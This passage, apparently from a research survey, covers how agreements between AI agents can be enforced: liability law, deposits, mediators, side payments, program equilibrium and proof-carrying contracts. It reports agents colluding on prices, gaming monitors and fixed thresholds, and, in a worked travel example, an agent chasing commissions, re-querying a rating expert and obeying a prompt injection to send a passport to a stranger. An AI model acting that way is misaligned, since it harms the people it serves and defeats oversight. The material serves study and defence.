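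An entry fee can replace the dues, and it wastes nothing if the organiser shares out the money. But a fee high enough to stop wealthy players from cheating and re-entering may keep poor players from joining. This happens in one example, where a given sum matters a hundred times more to poor players than to wealthy ones.

Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies one name per person for a given marketplace. A cryptographic method called a blind signature prevents the intermediary from learning which name it has certified. It works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter inside. Other players can then see everything a person has done in that marketplace under that name without knowing who the person is. For AI agents, the name would have to go to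 the person or firm behind the agent. If each copy of an agent got its own name, a firm could get more names by running more copies.

### Who answers for an agent today

The law starts from the people and firms that use automated systems. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on contracts that such systems form or carry out. A model law has force only in states that enact it. In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL (2025) treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own.

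Under Article 7, the parties can agree in advance on how to attribute automated actions, for example by accepting a platform's rules. If they haven't, an automated action counts as the action of the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court may look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. So if a supplier uses an agent to sell parts and the agent promises delivery on Wednesday, the promise is the supplier's, even if no employee read it.

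Suppose the supplier's agent mistakenly offers the shop $10,000 worth of parts for $10. Under Article 8, which states may leave out, the shop can't rely on the offer if the supplier could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew or should have known that the supplier didn't expect it. This protects a principal from its agent's strangest actions, but not from bad bargains the principal could have foreseen, such as the agent accepting a slightly low price.

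Attributing an agent's action to a person or firm doesn't determine what they owe for it. UNCITRAL leaves damages to ordinary contract law, and leaves open whether a firm that has paid for its agent's breach can recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. If the fault lies in the model, the supplier may be the only one able to correct it, so the penalty may fall on a firm that can do little except change suppliers.

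Contracts can fill some of these gaps. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are working with UNCITRAL to draft standard terms, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*. Their May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute's governing bodies had not approved.

### Principals that cannot pay

Making the principal answer for its agent does little good if the principal has no money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who may cause an accident and owe $100,000. To that person, a liability of $100,000 is the same as one of $30,000. If *A* stands for the assets that a court can reach, the basic condition becomes

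*p × (the smaller of F and A) ≥ g*

In the delivery game with 80% detection, a firm with assets of 1 gains 2 by cheating and expects to lose only 0.8, no matter how large the penalty is. Better detection wouldn't deter it either, because even a certain loss of 1 is smaller than the gain. For a firm with assets of 2.2, no increase in the penalty will deter cheating at 80% detection, but raising detection above about 91% will. A company could deliberately limit its losses this way by running its agents through a subsidiary with almost no assets.

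Shavell finds that people who can't pay in full take part in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. They also have less reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys cover for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. Strict liability makes people pay for any harm they cause, while a negligence rule makes them pay only if they failed to take proper care. Because taking care frees them from liability, a negligence rule gives some people with limited assets enough reason to be careful when strict liability would not. For an AI agent, proper care might include testing it and limiting its spending, though a court would have to decide how much testing was enough.

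One remedy is to admit only parties with enough assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that the best minimum is lower than the harm a party might cause. Someone whose assets fall just short of the possible harm has almost the right incentives, and excluding them would lose the benefits of their activity. Even a well-chosen minimum shuts out some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it is expected to cause.

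Compulsory insurance lets poorer parties take part by paying a premium. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm, so the expected harm is $10,000. Without insurance, that person expects to pay only $1,000. Cover of $500,000 costs $5,000, which brings the price of taking part closer to the expected harm.

How insurance affects care depends on what the insurer can observe. Without insurance, reducing the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $100. With the policy, the same precaution cuts the premium by $500 if the insurer can observe it. If the insurer can't, the premium stays the same and the precaution saves only $95, because the person has $95,000 left to lose after paying the $5,000 premium. If the policy covered the full $1 million, an unobserved precaution would save the person nothing. An insurer of AI agents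 would therefore want to see their instructions, permissions and records. Even then, it may be hard to judge how likely an agent is to break a contract, especially if the operator can change the model the next day.

A deposit avoids the need to collect money after a breach. If each firm in the delivery game hands 2.5 to a third party before the exchange and forfeits it for a detected breach, it doesn't matter what else the firm owns. Deposits also make new names less useful, because each name needs its own deposit. However, the money is tied up until the deal is finished and, as Friedman and Resnick point out, some authority has to decide whether a party has forfeited it.

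### Property and contract rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose that some AI systems should have something of their own to lose. They argue that highly capable systems with long-term goals should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. The proposal is for future systems whose goals differ from what people want, and its main purpose is to prevent violent conflict between them and humans.

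By default, the owner of such a system could switch it off or reprogram it at any time. Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening it with punishment would then add little, because it already expects to lose everything. A legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help either, because it would benefit the AI system only at humans' expense, so the system would expect humans to withdraw it as soon as that suited them. A contract not to attack each other would also be worthless. If one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody left to bring it, so the chance of collecting the penalty in the basic condition would be close to zero.

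Their solution is ordinary trade in small amounts. For example, an AI system might develop a vaccine in return for computing time, under a contract that a court can enforce. In their model, attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 once and ends the game, while each honest trade yields 3 and leaves both sides free to trade again. After 1,667 trades, the total gain from trade exceeds the gain from an attack. An attacker loses all future trade, and that loss serves as the penalty that no court could impose.

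The comparison depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But with a discount factor of *δ*, an endless series of trades is worth 3 ÷ (1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. For a less patient player, no number of trades is enough. These figures are illustrative, and larger gains from trade would lower the *δ* required. Even without discounting, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does best by attacking too.

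Salib and Goldstein discuss several objections to their own proposal. Property is a source of power, and an AI system could spend its earnings on weapons, influence or improving its own abilities. They would therefore make its rights conditional on not using its resources to become more dangerous to humans. An AI system could also copy itself and coordinate with its copies, which would disrupt the incentives in the model, so they would not give it a right to reproduce.

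Another objection is that humans may eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can be worthwhile even if AI systems are better at every task. If a system's computing time is most valuable in research, it may gain by paying people to maintain its servers. They accept that this argument could fail, for instance if humans used up energy that the system needed more than it needed their work. The system would then lose little by ending the trade.

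Today's agents act for a principal, and giving them a right to own property could make breach cheaper for that principal. A firm could give its agent $100, let the agent sign contracts worth thousands in the agent's own name, and treat the $100 as the most the firm could lose. This is Shavell's problem again, with the agent as the party that cannot pay. The right would raise the cost of breach only if the principal stayed liable for whatever the agent couldn't pay, or if the agent had to hold enough money or insurance before it could sign.

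## Mechanisms that make agreements hold

A penalty works only if somebody detects the breach and collects the money. Agents that meet once on an online marketplace may have nobody to do either, so researchers have looked for ways to make a breach unprofitable or impossible from the start. The simplest methods add one option to those the agents already have.

### Mediators and side payments

Suppose the marketplace in the delivery game offers a mediator, a third party that agents can let decide for them. The mediator publishes its rule in advance. If both agents hand over their decisions, it sends both the parts and the money. If only one does, it does not send that agent's half of the exchange.

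The supplier's agent can now delegate to the mediator, send the parts or keep them. If the buyer's agent has delegated, the supplier gets 3 by delegating too, 1 by keeping the parts and 0 by sending them. If the buyer's agent acts for itself, the mediator keeps the parts, which is the supplier's best move in that case. Delegating is therefore never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. The same is true for the buyer's agent, so both can delegate and get 3. The agents don't have to trust each other, only the mediator to follow its rule.

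A side payment changes the payoffs instead. Suppose the agents agree that if only one of them keeps its half, it pays the other 3:

| | Buyer's agent sends the money | Buyer's agent keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's agent sends the parts** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Supplier's agent keeps the parts** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Sending now earns each firm 3 whatever the other does, while keeping earns 2 or 1. Any payment above 2 makes sending better, and if both agents send, nobody pays. The payment also compensates a firm whose partner cheats, whereas a fine paid to the marketplace would not.

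Both sides need to accept the payments before they take effect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Jackson and Wilkie's 2005 result that unilateral promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Side payments can also achieve results that a mediator cannot. In an example from *CoopEval*, the first player gets 1 by staying out and 0 by helping the second player, who gains 10 from the help. If the second player promises to pay 5 for it, each ends up with 5. A mediator can only choose among the original outcomes, and none of them gives the first player more than 1.

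Before language-model agents were common, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) studied such contracts for programs that learn by trial and error. According to Tewolde and colleagues, that work shows that under some forms of contract, every stable outcome has the highest possible total payoff, though the gain may be divided very unequally. Ruling out worse stable outcomes is a stronger property than making good ones possible, and most mechanisms don't have it.

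### One theorem, very different scores

Tewolde and colleagues compared side payments and mediation with two older mechanisms. With repetition, the same agents meet again and can retaliate. With reputation, each agent meets a new partner every round and sees a record of that partner's past behaviour.

They prove one theorem that covers all four mechanisms. Suppose a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player prefers. Each mechanism then has an equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs of the better outcome. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough, and reputation also requires records that reach back to partners' earlier partners. The proof uses a version of permanent retaliation, with the bad equilibrium as the punishment. However, defecting and turning down every contract also remains an equilibrium under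 all four mechanisms, so experiments are needed to find out which equilibrium agents reach.

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompt told each to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas:

- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5. The one with the lower price earns more, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge $2.
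- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest another $4 in a business that quadruples it, while the other decides whether to share the proceeds.
- In the public goods game, three players share a pool that grows by half.

A fifth game, the stag hunt, served as a check and doesn't count towards the averages.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each proposed a mediator or a set of payments, then voted for every proposal it approved of. They played under the winning proposal, but could still reject the contract or refuse to let the mediator decide for them. In the repeated and reputation games, agents saw the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

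The table gives average scores, from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.227 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

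Contracts and mediation need only one agent to make a good proposal. At least one proposal usually won every agent's approval, and the agents then nearly always accepted the winning contract. Weaker models had more trouble with mediation. GPT-4o and Qwen often declined to let a mediator decide for them, even when it was well designed, and GPT-4o scored only 0.243.

Agents gained very different amounts under contracts, which the overall average does not show. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.138, which is possible because other players paid it. Claude averaged 0.557, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". A mechanism can therefore make agents cooperate and still leave one principal with a poor deal.

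Reputation did badly partly because all the models except Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Agents nearly always defected against a partner that had just defected, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. They scored lower when they could also see the records of earlier partners. Tewolde suggests that agents find a contract easier to understand because it spells out the new incentives, whereas a history needs interpretation.

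#### What selection changes

The last column of the table comes from the simulation in which better-scoring models spread, as they might in a market where users switch to them. Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the model that occasionally cooperates. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection removes the models that defect or can't use the mechanism, and cooperation becomes almost universal.

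The result for repetition is the most encouraging, because repetition requires no trusted third party. But the simulation only changes the proportions of six existing models, so it can't show what would happen if a developer trained a new model to exploit the mechanism.

Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to the versions tested, because CoopEval has just one or two of each mechanism. The proposals and votes may explain much of the success of contracts and mediation, and reputation might do better if agents could agree on what counts as bad behaviour. A larger practical limitation is that the software always made the agreed payments and the mediator always followed its rule. The experiment shows that agents can choose and use a reliable mechanism once someone has built it.

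### Cooperation between similar models

Agents might not need any enforcement if they expect to make the same choice. Suppose both agents in the delivery game plan to send, and the supplier's agent considers keeping the parts instead. If it thinks the buyer's agent will change its mind in the same way with probability *b*, it expects

*b × 1 + (1 − b) × 5 = 5 − 4b*

If *b* is above one half, this is less than the 3 it gets from sending. The reasoning is controversial, because the supplier's agent doesn't cause the buyer's agent to do anything. A player that considers only what its own choice causes will defect even against an exact copy.

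In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%, before they played a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. Their switch to cooperation was usually complete between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all above that. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

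The models relied on the similarity score far too readily. In another test, the researchers told them that the score came from comparing either answers to a particular set of questions or random dice rolls or coin tosses. Of five models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated the random comparisons as mostly meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when a random comparison gave a score of 100%. An agent could therefore cheat just by claiming to be similar.

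Measured similarity gave mixed results. When the similarity score came from comparing the models' answers about moral choices or personality, they achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than mediation achieved in CoopEval. Kundu and colleagues call the comparison with CoopEval rough because it uses different models and only one game. When the score came from a very difficult exam on which the models gave different answers, they defected almost every time. When the models judged similarity themselves, they achieved between 40% and 80% of the possible gain, depending on what they compared.

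### Commitments with different ways out

The parties to most agreements also have to decide how hard it should be to leave. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested commitments with different exit rules in three simulated financial settings.

In the first, fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank can pay everyone if they stay. If many withdraw, it has to sell assets at a discount and may fail, so a depositor that expects others to leave has reason to leave first. In the second, eight creditors decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets pay out later. In the third, a project launches only if it gets fourteen pledges from fifteen investors.

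The researchers compared three voluntary commitments with no commitment at all. In the bank run, they worked like this:

- With paid commitments, the bank offers depositors money to stay. Those who accept can't leave early, and they get the money only if the bank survives.
- With unpaid agreements, the bank asks depositors to stay for nothing. Those who sign can leave after one round's notice.
- With coalitions, depositors organise themselves. They can leave after giving notice but can't rejoin.

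The simulation enforced whatever the agents agreed to. Seven models each played every combination five times, with the same model in every role. The table shows how often the bank survived, the borrower paid everyone, or the project launched.

| | Bank run | Loan renewal | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid, no early exit | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid, exit after notice | 71% | 63% | 86% |
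| Coalition, exit after notice | 74% | 57% | 86% |

The strictest commitment did best only in crowdfunding. The three designs also differ in who pays and what agents can see, so this result doesn't show that weaker commitments are better. The bank has to count promised payments as debts, which weakens its finances and limits how many it can promise. Coalition members can see how much the others have committed.

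Timing seems to matter more. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Fu and colleagues argue that early commitments give the remaining agents a reason to stay. That fits the agents' written reasoning, though groups already inclined to stay may also have committed earlier.

The effects varied considerably between models. One of the two GPT models failed in all ten of its bank and loan runs with coalitions. In crowdfunding, Claude Sonnet agents launched the project every time with paid commitments and never in any other condition.

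### Programs that read each other

All these commitments need someone to enforce them, but in theory two agents can bind themselves without a third party if each can read the program that will make the other's choice.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied program equilibrium in 2004, according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program that reads the other program's source code before it moves. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

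The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players in the delivery game submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Unlike a promise, this commitment is credible because the player cannot intervene once the programs run.

Exact matching is brittle, however. If one player adds a comment to the code, the two programs no longer match and both defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Programs that two firms wrote separately would almost never match.

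*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots seem likely to get stuck, each waiting for proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that they don't. Let *φ* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □*φ* mean that *φ* has a proof:

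1. If *φ* has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so *φ* is true. In symbols, □*φ* → *φ*.
2. This follows from FairBot's code, so the formal system in which FairBot searches can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove □*φ* → *φ* can also prove *φ*.
4. A proof of *φ* therefore exists. Both FairBots find it, and both cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. It never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the formal system proves only true statements about the programs. It cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would earn more by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot defects against such a program and still cooperates with FairBot.

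A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that two FairBots with limited searches still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Researchers have since put this theory into the proof language Lean, with software that automatically writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

#### Tests with language models

Language models can write such programs and read them fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

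In a second experiment, agents using the Kimi K2 model wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten stages. Some were told to avoid deception and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried more tricks but didn't do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of selection on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either honest or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents that pursued only their own score always took over.

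The experiment is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it might appear. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and then relied more on the history of play. Since every program played ten rounds against the same opponent, ordinary retaliation could explain much of the cooperation.

### Why a neural network is hard to use as the program

A language model can't easily serve as its own commitment the way a short Python program can. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and a partner can learn very little about what it will do by reading them. To cooperate with a model, FairBot would need a proof that covers the whole calculation, including any randomness in how the model picks its words. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast these opaque weights with code that people can inspect, test and sometimes formally verify.

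Exact matching doesn't help either. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents are the same only if they share a model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent need different prompts even if everything else is identical. Showing the buyer's prompt to the seller would also reveal the highest price the buyer would pay.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of other agents' strategies. This is more practical than searching for proofs, but an approximate reading can be wrong, so it loses the guarantee that makes FairBot safe. A model can instead write a short program to act in its place, as in the experiments with Kimi K2. That works if the whole decision fits into a short program, which is unlikely for a job such as arranging a trip.

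### A travel contract with a proof for every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, avoid the problem by checking an agent's actions rather than its reasoning. In their example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may have its own reasons to prefer certain hotels.

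The two sides sign a contract in a precise formal language. It has the following parts:

- The clauses, which must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- An expert that supplies the ratings. This is a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, which judges hotels from photos and reviews.
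- The goal, which is a confirmed booking for each of the three nights and a granted visa.
- An escrow of €300, separate from the travel budget, which goes to the agency if it reaches the goal.
- An ending for failure. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the escrow back.

The agency's agent then works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the escrow and the passport. The agent can affect the outside world only by asking the Airlock to use one of the contract's tools. Before signing, both sides use remote attestation to confirm which software the Airlock is running.

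Each request must come with a proof that the action keeps to the clauses. The Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. Let *v* be the information the agent can see, *s* a state of the task that fits this information, and *s′* any state that could arise during or after the action. *C(s)* means that the clauses hold in state *s*, and *D(s, s′)* means that the tool's description allows the action to lead from *s* to *s′*. The agent has to prove that, for every *s* and *s′*,

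*if View(s) = v, C(s) and D(s, s′), then C(s′)*

It also has to show that the tool's description covers the action. Otherwise, an action with no described results would pass automatically.

For a hotel booking, the proof can be simple arithmetic. If the agent has already committed €900 and wants to book a room for at most €600, the total can't exceed €1,500. Before allowing the booking, the Airlock only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. The world may change while the agent prepares its proof, so the proof has to allow for a limited delay, after which it expires.

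#### From the first booking to the payment

The agent in the example is not especially honest and first tries to book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Belvedere has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent asks the expert for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again, but the Airlock has recorded the first answer and returns the same 5. The agent then tries the Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for €900.

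Next, the agent downloads its email and finds an instruction to send the passport to an unfamiliar address. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to control an agent through text that it reads. The agent tries to obey, but it can't prove that the address belongs to the consulate, so the passport isn't sent. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the attack or determine why the agent preferred the Belvedere.

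The agent then tries to collect its fee while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock refuses again. Once the remaining nights are booked, the passport has gone to the consulate and the visa has arrived, the agent can prove it has reached the goal. The Airlock then pays the agency €300 without asking the family.

This last step protects the agency, because the family can't withhold the final payment as customers in ContractSim often did. The family has less protection if the job fails. It gets its escrow back, but the contract has no clause refunding hotel bookings if the consulate refuses the visa.

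### What is proved and what must still be trusted

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the clauses hold from the contract's start to its end, whatever the agent requests, even if it is careless, hijacked or malicious. They also prove that the agency gets paid only if the contract's records meet the goal, and that the contract otherwise ends in the agreed way. A Lean version of the theory is public.

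None of the assumptions concerns the agent's intentions, but several concern the system around it:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The description of each tool includes everything that could happen when the agent uses it, including errors and changes from outside.
- The contract starts in a state that meets the clauses, and the Airlock's own actions keep it there.
- The Airlock runs as designed, and the agent has no other way to act.
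- The records match the world. If the booking service charges an undisclosed fee, the recorded total may be within budget when the real one isn't.
- The clauses, if they hold, give the parties the protection they want.

Many of these assumptions are easier to check than an agent's character, because they stay the same whichever agent does the job. Reusable modules for common tasks such as payments could spread the work of checking over many contracts. The parties can also agree in advance who is responsible for each assumption. For example, a payment company could take responsibility for respecting charge limits. If it fails to, the family must again claim compensation and faces the same difficulties in collecting it.

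The guarantee covers safety, not whether the agent completes its task. An agent that does nothing breaks no clause, and an agent that can't find a proof can't act, even if its plan is safe. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured whether agents can find proofs quickly and efficiently enough for ordinary work. Their theory also covers only one acting agent under one contract, though they plan to extend it to several agents that share resources.

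Like the coded contracts in CT-Bench, this design prevents the agents from breaching the agreement, so they need to trust each other less. The size of the penalty then matters only for failures the Airlock can't prevent.

### Limits on money, tokens and time

The Agent Contracts of Ye and Tan are less ambitious and much easier to set up. They require no proofs, because a program adds up what an agent has used and stops the agent when it reaches a limit. The family could limit the travel agent to 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and two hours of work.

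Every active contract ends in one of four ways. The agent fulfils it, violates it by using up a resource, runs out of time, or has the contract cancelled from outside. To decide whether the agent has succeeded, the program adds the weights of the conditions it has met:

*w₁[φ₁] + w₂[φ₂] + … + wₖ[φₖ] ≥ θ*

Here *[φᵢ]* is 1 if the agent has met condition *φᵢ* and 0 otherwise, *wᵢ* is the condition's weight, and *θ* is the pass mark. The parties have to choose the weights carefully. If the hotels have a weight of 0.8, the visa has a weight of 0.2, and the pass mark is 0.8, the agent can succeed without getting a visa.

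The limits also apply when an agent delegates, since it could otherwise exceed its budget by passing work to subagents. An agent with 100,000 tokens can give 60,000 to one subagent and 30,000 to another, but it can't then give 20,000 to a third. Ye and Tan found no violations of this rule in their experiments.

The two kinds of contract differ most in what they prevent. Before each call, the Airlock requires proof that the highest possible charge will fit within the budget, whereas Ye and Tan's program may detect an overrun only after it happens. A spending limit does not stop an agent from emailing a passport to a thief, because the email takes very few tokens. Ye and Tan's contracts can restrict which tools an agent may use, but an agent that has to send the passport to the consulate needs a tool that could also send it to the thief.

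A resource limit is probably enough for a team that mainly wants to avoid a surprise bill. The formal proofs are worth the effort when a single wrong action would do serious harm.

### Terms that miss what the parties meant

All these mechanisms enforce the terms they are given, but none can verify that those are the terms the parties wanted. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so an agent could satisfy every clause with bookings that can't be used together.

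Their own travel contract has a similar gap. It requires a booking for each of three nights and a good rating for each hotel, but it doesn't mention a city. Under a literal reading, the agency could book well-rated hotels in three different countries and still be paid.

CoopEval makes writing contracts look easier than it is, because its payoff tables show exactly what each player wants. A contract there can refer directly to the moves and payoffs, but a family planning a holiday has no such table. Even so, the models sometimes wrote bad contracts. In the trust game, only 50% to 67% of most models' proposals would have made cooperation an equilibrium, compared with 83% of Claude's. In ContractSim, where more could go wrong, agents usually didn't specify what should happen if problems arose.

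Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to draft the formal clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but that nobody wants. The family might then notice the trip to three countries before signing and add a clause about the city. The researchers have not tested how well this works, and a drafting agent can overlook the same things as the family. The other side may also propose clauses that look reasonable but subtly favour it.

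The parties could instead let an expert model judge the whole trip before the Airlock pays. That would catch many absurd results without anyone having to foresee them. But the agency would then be paid for satisfying the expert, and it could write its description of the trip to get a good verdict, just as a hotel could write its own to get a higher rating.

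## When binding agreements do harm

A contract can say exactly what its parties want and still harm others. Suppose two suppliers' agents agree never to sell the shop a part for less than $20. A program holds a deposit from each supplier, and if one sells for less, the program pays that supplier's deposit to the other. The agreement will probably hold, and the shop will pay more than if the suppliers had distrusted each other.

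Credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit all sides, but they can also make threats more efficient, as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes in its survey of how powerful AI systems might bind themselves.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The CooperBench pairs wanted the same result and didn't get it, which is miscoordination. The agents in the delivery game are in conflict. Colluding agents cooperate successfully at someone else's expense.

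Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make failures more likely. One is commitment and trust, which covers a lack of trust that prevents useful deals and the malicious use of commitments. The others are unequal information, the networks that connect agents, the pressures that select some agents over others, unstable feedback between agents, goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, and security weaknesses found only in groups.

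### How a cartel holds together

A cartel is a group of sellers that agree to limit competition, usually to keep prices high. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 per item, and 100 customers will each pay up to $20 for one. The customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

- If both sellers charge $20, each earns $500.
- If one cuts its price to $19, it sells to everyone and earns $900, while the other earns nothing.
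- If they undercut each other until both charge $11, each earns $50.

These payoffs rank in the same order as those in the delivery game, so the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller needs a reason to believe the other's promise, a way to notice a price cut and a way to punish it. The threat of permanent retaliation can deter price cuts if the discount factor is at least (900 − 500) ÷ (900 − 50), or about 0.47. Two sellers with an even chance of meeting again can therefore keep the price at $20, which costs the customers $900 more in total than a price of $11.

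Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, points out that sellers may be unable to agree on prices if the law won't enforce their agreement. This protects customers only as long as cartels need courts to enforce their agreements. Agents that can use an automatic escrow or read each other's programs may not need courts.

Anthropic tested whether agents would collude in a pricing game with three to eight sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

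Equal prices don't prove collusion, since fierce competition between sellers with equal costs also produces them. Anthropic calls the price matching collusion, but its account doesn't give the price levels that would settle the question. The agreed minimum prices are clearer evidence. Closing private channels may not be enough to prevent collusion, because a public price can both signal an offer and reveal a breach.

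### A written ban and a schedule of fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop collusion in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each made two products and could see past quantities, prices and profits, but couldn't send messages. Firms in this position can collude by dividing the market so that each dominates one product.

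The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the firms just maximised profit. Under the second, their prompts also banned collusion. Under the third, a program monitored the market and applied a published schedule of sanctions. These started with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and ended with suspension from the market. Firms could regain good standing by competing again.

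The researchers ran each set of rules 90 times, with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised and dominated products than the Nash equilibrium predicts.

| | No rules | Written ban | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
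| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The ban on collusion had little effect overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. But in ContractSim, a single sentence telling agents to keep their contracts greatly reduced breaches. The models differed, but the instructions also differed in how easily agents could tell whether they were complying. An agent can easily tell whether it has paid a bill, whereas an agent running a firm that gradually specialises in its more profitable product may not recognise this as collusion.

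Like a penalty for breach, the sanctions deter collusion only if the expected loss from them exceeds the extra profit from colluding. But the threat alone was rarely enough, since the program warned or punished firms in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Much of the improvement probably came from firms that changed course after a sanction.

The measurement also has a weakness. The program looked for specialisation and market dominance, the same two things that determined the score. Firms that learned to avoid those signs would look less collusive even if they kept prices high in another way, such as by both producing less of everything. The program also watched for firms that moved in step, but the score didn't count this. Profits fell by 16%, though fines account for some of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds and that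 markets with more than two firms need testing.

Using models from different companies didn't prevent collusion. Without rules, the mixed pairs scored between 2.93 and 3.60, and the matched pairs between 2.80 and 3.20.

### The advantage of committing first

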